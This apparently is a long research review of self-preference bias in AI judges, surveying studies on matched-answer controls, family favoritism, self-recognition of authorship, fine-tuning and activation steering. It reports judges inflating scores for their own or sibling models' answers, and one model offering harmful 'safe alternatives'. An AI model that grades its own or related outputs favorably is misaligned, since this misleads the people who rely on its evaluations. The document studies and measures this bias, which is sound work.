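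Open-ended tasks have a further problem because models produce the labels. For general instructions, translation and truthfulness, the label was the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Pairs of these models agreed moderately well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.60 and 0.68. Some answers labeled worse were probably at least as good as the opponent's, so a judge that chose them was not making a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may have other biases and recommend human labels for future work.

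### How certain the judges were

If guessing explains most of the harmful rate, judges should be less certain on questions they failed. Roytburg and colleagues measured certainty with binary entropy, which for a vote probability p is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the judge splits its vote evenly and 0 when it is certain. In 41 of 56 experiments, entropy was higher on questions the judge had answered incorrectly than on those it had answered correctly. This supports the premise of the control, although the size of the entropy gap only weakly predicted the harmful rate (correlation of 0.25).

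They also compared the entropy of votes on the judge's own wrong answers with that on the matched answers. The two had a correlation of 0.85 across judges and datasets. They take this as a sign that the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from who wrote the answer.

This second result is weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because entropy ignores which answer the judge favors. A judge that gave its own wrong answers a vote of 80% and another model's matched wrong answers a vote of 20% would be strongly biased, but the entropy would be 0.72 bits in both cases. Entropy can show that a judge finds a question hard, but only the subtraction can show whether it favors its own answers.

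### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have applied this exact control to the frontier models of 2026. Ansari and colleagues tested such models, but without a matched answer. Two other studies come closer to addressing how much self-preference remains after controlling for quality or difficulty, and their results differ.

Chae and colleagues, who cite the 89.6% figure, analyzed how ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ingredients that the models had chosen. Using a regression that adjusts for how severe each judge is and how good each model's choices are, they found that judges rated their own sets 0.18 points higher than expected on the seven-point scale. But two of the ten judges gave nearly all sets one of two adjacent scores, and excluding them reduced the effect to 0.003 points. Chae and colleagues see this as further evidence that apparent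 self-preference is largely a measurement artifact. Their design makes a null result more likely, though, because the models chose from a list of sentences that someone else had written, so a judge had no wording or reasoning of its own to prefer. The regression also estimates an average across judges, and the effect differed widely between judges in a version that let it vary.

Pombal and colleagues found a large effect that remained under a similar control. They gave each judge a program and one test at a time, asked whether the program would pass, and ran the code to get the correct verdict. When GPT-5's own programs had failed a test, it wrongly said they would pass 38% of the time, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by models from other families. GPT-5 might have failed harder tests, so they then kept only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still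 about 5 times as likely to say that its own failed program would pass as one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 times as likely as one by GPT-OSS 120B and 12 times as likely as one by Qwen3 235B. On medical answers, where a vote of five models determined the verdicts treated as correct, the same comparison gave ratios of only 1.3 to 1.5.

Because this comparison holds the test constant, it is the closest to a matched answer for a recent model, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5's bugs may be subtler. Pombal and colleagues therefore also grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's overall ratio of 20 fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the easiest group GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. The exact ratios are uncertain because each comparison had only 200 to 250 shared failures and tests of the same program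 tend to fail together. Still, subtler bugs are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A more plausible cause is that GPT-5 misread some tasks when it wrote the programs and misread them again when it judged them. It would then be agreeing with its own mistake, and a matched answer cancels that preference only if the other model misread the task in the same way.

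## Holding the answer fixed and comparing judges

Essays and medical advice rarely have an answer key, so researchers can't count how often a judge wrongly prefers its own answers. They can still show the same answer to several judges. If the model that wrote the answer rates it higher than the others do, the gap must come from a difference between the judges rather than the quality of the answer, because they all read the same text. That difference need not be the model's preference for its own answers.

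### Outside judges as a stand-in for the truth

*Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote of three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the "gold judgment" of which of two answers is better. Its bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give those answers.

On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. This was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave Qwen's answers but lower than the 54.5% from the gold judgments. Qwen's bias score is therefore −2.2 points, although comparing it with Llama alone would suggest that it favors its own answers.

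The score comes from a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be the true gap in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, and let b be a bonus that the judge adds to its own answer. Then:

Chance of choosing its own answer = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability σ(δ), so the bias score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). The same bonus raises the score more when the answers are close in quality. A bonus of 0.5 raises the chance from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3). A fair comparison between two judges therefore needs opponents about equally well matched to each judge.

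A judge that guesses can also get a high bias score. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, partly because Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, it scores 40 points without favoring itself. The 0.5B model's high score may therefore reflect an inability to judge.

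Among stronger judges, the scores are small enough that errors in the gold judgments matter. Of three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary chat version scored 2.6 points, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.8, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.6. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model and gave the large one a win rate of 63%, compared with 66% in the gold judgments. The two win rates differ by three points, but the gold judgments matched the annotators' on only 74% of individual pairs. Always choosing the large model would have matched the annotators on 63%.

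### Eight models ranking one another's medical answers

Ansari and colleagues compared ranks instead of win rates, and used the models under test as each other's outside judges. For each answer:

Rank bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive rank bias means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the outside judges do. Suppose seven outside judges rank an answer 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, for an average of 4, and its own model ranks it 2. The rank bias is then +2. If the outside judges rank a weak answer seventh on average and its own model ranks it sixth, the bias is +1. The model's win rate would not reveal this bias, because the model puts five other answers above its own.

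The study included two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. For each of the 620 clinical questions, every judge received all eight answers in random order without names. It scored them on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them by overall clinical judgment. The average rank bias was +1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favored their own answers.

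The table shows the results for each judge. The two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published biases and win rates. Score bias is the score a judge gave its own answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, minus the average score from the other judges.

| Judge | Average rank from outside judges | Average rank from itself | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
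| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Ranks work better here than scores because they cancel out a judge's overall strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, so it must have scored the other models' answers lower still.

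However, a model can't rank its own answers higher than first. The outside judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its rank bias could not have been much above +1, and it came very close to that limit. Its smaller figure therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers could move up more places.

The outside judges also inflate the measure slightly, because each promotes its own answer and so pushes the rest down. If a judge ranks its own answer p positions higher than a neutral ranking would, the other seven answers drop by p/7 on average. The measured bias is then p + p/7, so an average of 1.22 corresponds to a promotion of about 1.07 positions.

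The bias persisted in several checks. Correcting for the order of the answers left its size unchanged. It was about the same when judges ranked 100 of the questions without the five criteria, and slightly smaller when they saw the authors' names (1.15 positions instead of 1.24 on the same 200 questions). The bias was positive in every medical specialty, and the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would produce.

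Ansari and colleagues also had the eight models play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations at two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 positions, with no clear trend with length. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place overall at two turns to last at eight, but at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did. This is good evidence that the bias measure doesn't simply reflect the quality of the conversations.

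### Favoring a sibling's answers

Judges in the same study ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher, on average, than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't show by itself whether a model favors the other model in its family.

Combining the two published averages gives a rough estimate of each preference. Let x be the number of positions by which a judge favors its own answer, and y the number by which it favors its sibling's, both compared with the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of x and y, so (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The original measure counts the sibling among the seven outside judges, which moves their average y/7 closer to the judge's own ranking, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 1.39 and y ≈ 1.16.

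On this estimate, a judge favors its sibling's answers almost as much as its own. The calculation assumes that both figures weight all rankings equally, and it averages across four families, which may differ widely. Still, it suggests that most of the measured bias comes from something the two models share, such as a writing style or criteria for a good answer.

### Separating strictness, quality and family

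Regression can separate these influences even when the judges use different scales. The usual model treats each score as a sum:

Score = strictness of the judge + quality of the answer + same-family bonus + chance

Suppose judge A gives its own answer 8 and judge B's answer 6, while judge B gives both answers 7. If both judges add the same bonus to their own answers, the bonus must be 1 and A's answer must really be better by 1. These four scores alone can't show whether one judge adds a larger bonus than the other.

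In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues developed a statistical method for measuring self-preference bias. After adjusting for answer quality, they found a bias toward answers from the judge's own model family, according to the summary in *Who Judges Matters*.

*Who Judges Matters* shows how easily such an analysis can go wrong. Its four judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. On 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. An obvious measure of family preference is how much more often a judge supports its own family than the other three, but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers. Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looked heavily biased at 16 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked neutral at −0.4.

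Comparing judges on the same family's answers removes this problem. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi's answers (49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others), 8.4 points for Gemma's and 3.4 points for Llama's. The average was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

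A permutation test checked whether chance could produce such a pattern. The test repeatedly shuffles which judge gave which verdicts and recalculates the difference each time. At most one of 5,000 shuffles gave a difference as large as the real one. The preference also remained in a regression that accounted for answer length, similarity of style and estimated quality, and it remained after human verdicts on the same pairs were added. The human verdicts are a noisy check, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

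The 6.7-point difference may understate the preference in these judges. More than half of the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and the analysis counted those pairs as ties, which add nothing to the average even if the judge had a preference. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the difference was 21.1 points, but that isn't a corrected estimate because those pairs come disproportionately from judges whose verdicts changed less often.

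*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found a bias that simple averages had not revealed. The benchmark tests how models respond to 500 prompts involving a risk to a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether each response was acceptable, and all three were also among the models tested. The failure rates each judge assigned showed no strong sign that it favored its own model family.

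They then fitted a regression to 7,489 individual verdicts, with terms for the judge, the model that responded and whether the two came from the same family. The same-family coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the judge and the responding model shared a family. If an outside judge had a 30% chance of rejecting a response, a judge from the same family would have about a 23% chance. Each of the three families had only one model in this analysis, so it can't separate a preference for the judge's own family from a preference for the judge's own model. Each prompt also contributed up to 15 verdicts, which the regression appears to treat as independent, so the tiny p-value probably overstates the estimate's certainty. The bias didn't change the overall ranking of the models much.

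### Building pairs of equal quality

Another approach compares only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each model judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they used pairs that contained none of the judge's own answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked it both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of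 pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, for a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, at −22.9 points, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%.

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored the other models' answers and three were close to neutral. But seven of the 20 were poor judges. They picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and four of them did little better than chance. Among the other 13, six clearly favored themselves, four clearly favored others and three showed little bias. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

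These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ansari and colleagues, in which every judge favored itself. The models and questions differed, but the method may also explain the conflict. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that counts as equal, so many of the "equal" pairs are probably unequal. In a check on deliberately difficult pairs, the method and human experts agreed 79.8% of the time on whether the two answers were equally good.

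The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste, such as a liking for long answers, which Yang and colleagues meant it to do. Its definition counts each pair of other models twice, with each answer as the target once. When the judge is consistent on a pair, it picks the target in exactly one of the two cases. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its taste. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order, but a judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points will still appear to favor itself. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might score negatively because GPT-5 and Gemini value its style more than it does.

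Their remedy is to have the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these criteria wins overall. In the four strongly biased models they tested, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10 to 19% on average, depending on how the 31.5% was averaged. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

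### A permutation test that found no preference

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for family preference in how judges scored health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and found none. Three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families, answered the same questions, and 40 judges, including several trained versions of those three models, scored the answers.

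For each question, the researchers calculated how far a judge's score for an answer was above or below its average for the three answers. They subtracted the same figure for human raters, to remove real differences in quality, and then the average for judges from other families, to remove tastes that all the judges shared. The remainder was the extra credit given only by judges from the answer's own family. It was +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama. Comparing these values with 20,000 random reassignments of judges to families gave p-values between 0.58 and 0.95, so differences of this size would often arise by chance.

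This result is a useful counterexample, but the judges performed badly on the task. The 14 untrained judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores and 0.18 with each other. When scores contain so little information about the answers, a preference for one family's answers may be too weak to detect. The null result also concerns whole families, so it doesn't rule out a bias in a particular model.

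### When a judge's standards differ from the panel's

All of these designs except the human checks measure a judge against other models, and models can agree with each other for the wrong reasons. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by five models and three people. On whether the language was acceptable, two models agreed about as well as two people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but a model and a person agreed much less (0.207). Judgments of whether an answer contained made-up information showed a similar pattern. The gap was much smaller for whether an answer met the task's requirements, which is easier to check (0.418 between a model and a person, 0.474 between two people).

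Adding more judges doesn't necessarily fix this, because averaging reduces the models' individual errors but not the ones they share. Averaging the five models' scores brought them closer to the human scores, but each additional model helped less. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match the human ratings as well as one more person does, except on the task requirements.

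A model can therefore look biased because it disagrees with the panel. Suppose seven judges rank thorough medical answers higher, while an eighth ranks short ones higher on the grounds that busy physicians need them. The eighth model also writes short answers and ranks its own first, so its rank bias is positive. Yet it might rank a short answer from any other model just as highly. Whether its ranking is a mistake depends on what physicians need, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review when they published.

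The same explanation could apply to *CAREBench*. GPT-5.4 often refused a harmful request and then offered a "safe alternative" that was still useful for causing harm. If its standard for acceptable responses allows these, it will both write them and approve them, whichever model wrote them.

The evidence on families fits this explanation fairly well. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* favored their families without seeing their own answers, and the estimate from the medical rankings suggests judges favor their siblings' answers nearly as much as their own. But a judge might also mistake a sibling's text for its own, so these results don't rule out a preference for the apparent author. Either way, the favored model gains an advantage on a leaderboard. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having an unrelated model write answers that meet the judge's standards, then checking whether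 the judge ranks them as highly as its own answers.

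## Whether models favor their text because they recognize it

A judge that favors its own answers even when they are unlabeled may recognize them. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested whether this recognition causes the preference. If it does, training a judge to recognize its own text should also make it favor that text more.

### Recognition and preference in news summaries

The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections: XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries written by people, and CNN/DailyMail, which has three or four short highlights per article. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized the same articles in the same formats. The researchers then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. In one test, they asked which summary it had written, and in another, which one it preferred. They also showed the model summaries one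 at a time, asking it in separate tests to rate the summary and to judge whether it had written it.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it tended to answer that it had not written the summary, even when it had.

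The researchers had no independent judgments of which summaries were better, so they checked whether the models contradicted each other. Suppose model A prefers its own summaries to model B's 70% of the time, and B prefers its own to A's 60% of the time. If A is right, B's summaries are better only 30% of the time, so the two models can't both be right. Their self-preference scores add up to 1.3, but would add up to 1 if the models agreed. In the study, the scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of models.

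When two models' self-preference scores add up to more than 1, Panickssery and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of undeserved self-preference, but a judge that guesses can produce the same result. If GPT-4's summaries are better 80% of the time and GPT-4 judges them correctly, its score is 0.8. If Llama 2 guesses, its score is 0.5, and the sum is 1.3 even though neither model favors itself. Llama 2 did behave much like a guesser, since it reversed nearly all of its CNN/DailyMail choices when the summaries swapped places. A later reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, which added quality labels, found no sign that GPT-4 favored its own summaries when they were worse.

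### Training a judge to recognize itself

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the existing models further on a small set of examples. The examples were pairs of summaries of 500 articles, each labeled to show which summary the model had written. The other 500 articles were kept for testing. The paper reports that both models recognized their own summaries with over 90% accuracy after this training. Its detailed results match that figure for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2, which picked its own summary regardless of the order in which the two were shown on at most 65% of pairs.

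Across versions of the models, preference for their own text increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize it. Training GPT-3.5 on one news collection also tended to raise both scores on the other.

A line like this could arise if training had improved the models' summaries, making them both easier to identify and more deserving of preference. To check, the researchers had judges compare the fine-tuned models' summaries with those of the original models. Excluding runs that produced broken text, the judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries only 46% of the time on average, so better writing doesn't explain the line. The check can't rule out that a model first decides which summary it prefers and then claims that one as its own.

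The researchers also trained versions of both models on unrelated questions: which summary was longer, which had more vowels and which was easier to read. Two more versions learned either to always answer "1" or to answer at random. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after each kind of training on that dataset. Each score is the model's average confidence in its own summary, so 0.5 means no lean either way.

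| Training given to GPT-3.5 | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognizing its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Readability | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1", or random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control versions fall on the same line as the others, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that the fine-tuning itself did not distort the results. But the control versions also suggest a simpler explanation for the line, which is that the model seems to have kept answering the question it was trained on, even when given a different prompt. This would be an easy habit to learn, since the prompts looked alike and all required a "1" or a "2". After training on length, GPT-3.5 denied writing its own summaries about as often as it rejected them, presumably because they were usually the shorter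 ones. Training on vowel count had almost the same effect, as expected if longer summaries contain more vowels.

A model trained to recognize its own summaries might have learned to pick the summary it identified as its own even when asked which one it preferred. The hypothesis that recognition causes preference is also consistent with the control results, if training on length changed which summaries the model took to be its own and its preference changed accordingly. The linear relationship between recognition and preference isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

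Greater confidence could also raise both recognition and preference scores. Suppose a model's score is σ(k × m), where σ is the logistic function, m is the model's lean toward its own summary, and k is how decisively it answers. With leans of 0.20 for recognition and 0.25 for preference, the scores are 0.55 and 0.56 when k is 1, and 0.88 and 0.92 when k is 10. Both scores rise although neither lean changes. Training did make GPT-3.5 more decisive, reducing the share of XSUM pairs on which its recognition answer depended on the order of the summaries from 58% to 10%. But both CNN/DailyMail scores started below 0.5, where added confidence would more likely have lowered them, and they rose to 0.96 and 0.97.

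Some evidence comes from models that weren't fine-tuned. On individual pairs, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with its preference for that summary. This correlation could also arise if both depended on how good the model judged the summary to be.

### Swapping the names

In another experiment, the researchers put a source label after each summary and tested both correct and swapped labels. On XSUM, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference score for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32 and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46, so both models preferred the other summary when it was labeled as theirs. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and GPT-3.5 slightly favored the other summary with either labeling. The labels did not affect Llama 2's preferences on either dataset.

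This shows that a belief about authorship can change a judge's preference, at least for some models and texts. A 2026 experiment by Chae and colleagues supports this, since the label was the only factor with a significant effect on the ratings. But both experiments gave the judge an author label, so neither shows that judges work out authorship for themselves without one.

Panickssery and colleagues described their results as initial evidence and wrote that confirming the cause would require tools for examining a model's internal workings. They hypothesized that a model with a greater ability to recognize its own text will have a stronger self-preference. They did not claim to have shown that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognized that summary as its own.

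### Claiming the best answer

Other studies soon questioned whether models recognize their own text at all. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions" whose answers should help a model recognize itself. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, and each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

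Some models did well on particular questions, but none recognized itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 was systematically picking the other model's answer as its own. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers, and the ranking these choices produced resembled public leaderboards. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. The researchers concluded that models try to pick the best answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

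Preference could instead cause apparent recognition. A model that assumes the better text is its own will have matching recognition and preference scores even if it knows nothing about its own style. If its answers are better in 80% of pairs, it will appear to recognize itself 80% of the time. However, Davidson and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they inferred which answers were "best" from the models' own choices.

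Obvious habits also helped some models recognize their own text. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude picked its own answer 82% of the time when the answers had such an opening and 62% of the time when they had neither such an opening nor a refusal.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave newer models a harder task. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then tried to pick the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right 10–11% of the time, about the 10% expected from random guessing. Between 94% and 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. About half of the models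 never named themselves as an author.

Bai and colleagues argue that recognition is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference. But their test requires a model to know its own name as well as its own style. In some of its written reasoning, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that had not been released. In those cases it could not have answered correctly even if the text had seemed familiar. Nearly all the models could name their own family, so confusion about names explains only part of the failure.

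### Why pairs and single texts give different results

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it had written each text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so it could have scored 90% by always answering "no". The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 73.5% on pairs of summaries because the two formats measure different things.

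A yes/no answer depends on how willing a model is to claim any text. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 5% for its own text and 2% for another model's. It will answer "no" to both and appear to recognize nothing, but comparing the two probabilities shows that it ranked the texts correctly. Panickssery and colleagues used such a comparison even when the model judged one summary at a time, and their formula would give this model a recognition score of 5/(5+2), or 0.71. GPT-5 showed this reluctance in one case, reasoning that it should say "no" because claiming authorship without certainty was not a good idea.

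Pairs also give the model more evidence, because it can see how the two texts differ. But they make it easy to pick the better text, which can raise accuracy far above 50% when the other text is weaker and lower it below 50% when the other text is stronger.

The most systematic comparison of the formats, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Recognition was usually better, and varied more, with pairs than with single texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 80% or more on all four kinds of text, while most models were close to chance on single texts.

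In both formats, a judge's accuracy depended partly on the difference in quality between the judge and the other author. This difference, measured by Elo ratings from human votes on an online leaderboard, explained 23–34% of the variation in accuracy. With pairs, the models' recognition and preference scores were also closely related, with one explaining 61–89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text.

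Quality doesn't seem to fully explain how well judges recognize their own text. The researchers estimated how accurately each judge would tell its own text from that of an author with the same rating. The average was 60% with pairs and 54% with single texts, and 21 of 23 judges were above 50% with pairs. However, two authors with the same rating may still differ in quality on a given task, and the study did not control for length or correctness. The estimates suggest that models have a modest ability to recognize their own text, though this ability varies a great deal between models.

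### Training a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also improved on the 2024 fine-tuning experiment. They trained three models to recognize their own text, then had them rank answers from several models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark. Ranking a set of answers is less like the training task than choosing "1" or "2" is, so a simple answering habit is less likely to carry over from training.

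After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 positions higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own an average of 0.45 positions higher. Llama 3.1 8B instead ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

The researchers then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 positions higher. The researchers argue that judges favor text they claim as their own, because greater sensitivity to style alone would not explain why a judge favors the model whose text it was trained to claim.

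This is the strongest evidence that teaching a model to claim certain text can make it favor that text, but it doesn't show whether believing it is the author causes the preference. Training that rewards a model for picking Qwen's text could teach it to favor Qwen's style in any comparison, and the effect was largest when the training most resembled judging. A useful control would train a model to pick out Qwen's text without claiming to have written it. If the model then favored Qwen just as much, a belief in its own authorship would not be needed to explain the effect. The experiment also shows only that training can produce this preference, and the preferences of ordinary judges may have other causes.

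### Authorship inside the model

Researchers have since built some of the tools that the summary study lacked. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for a representation of authorship inside a small chat model. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the summary study.) A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired texts to get a "self-recognition" direction.

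Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model claim practically any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model disown practically any text, whoever the author was. Removing the direction entirely reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Adding it only to the words of one text in a pair tended to make the model pick that text as its own.

The direction clearly affects the model's answers about authorship, but it may not strictly represent "written by me" and might partly represent text that sounds like a chat assistant. Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, while unpleasant or highly technical texts activated it least. The model's behavior also fits this interpretation. When texts were cut to equal length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing but largely lost the ability to distinguish it from other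 chat models' writing.

Ackerman and Panickssery did not ask the model which text it preferred. Adding the direction while the model reads one of two equally good texts, then asking it which is better, would test the hypothesis on individual choices, which fine-tuning can't do. If the model favored that text, researchers would still need to check that it wasn't just responding to a more cheerful tone.

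Other work suggests that models hold more information about authorship than their answers reveal. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models of about 8 billion parameters could recognize their own writing when shown one text at a time, and all three averaged below 50% accuracy. The researchers then trained a classifier to infer the author from each model's final-layer activations, and altered those activations so that the model gave the classifier's answer. Average accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. These figures measure the classifier, which learned from labeled examples, so they don't show that the models use this information themselves. For the Qwen model, accuracy was 99.5% against human text but 66% against text by Llama. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also used activations to separate models' news summaries from human ones, and found that this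 worked at nearly every layer.

A model may also react to its own text without being asked who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read each other's answers to 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. A version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference. Authorship may therefore still affect a judge that does poorly on explicit recognition tests, though this study did not measure preferences.

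The same paper found that a model's explicit reports about its own replies rely on a different mechanism. Llama 3.1 70B could often tell when the researchers had inserted the opening of its reply, even though the inserted words came from its own answer to a more specific prompt. It compared the reply with a stored plan for what it was going to discuss, and changing that plan changed its judgment. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a similar check against earlier intentions could underlie self-recognition. Such a check could work within a single conversation, but a judge that grades an old answer in a new session has no stored plan to compare it with.

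## Familiar wording and shared beliefs as causes

A judge can favor its own text without recognizing it. It may prefer predictable wording, and its own wording is usually very predictable to it. It may also work out the question again, reach the same conclusion as before, and choose the answer that agrees. Either cause could explain why some judges favor their own work but fail recognition tests.

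### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models actually read tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the N words that did come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the three words of the reply "Paris, of course" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the reply's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. For another model that gives each word a probability of 1/10, the same reply has a perplexity of 10.

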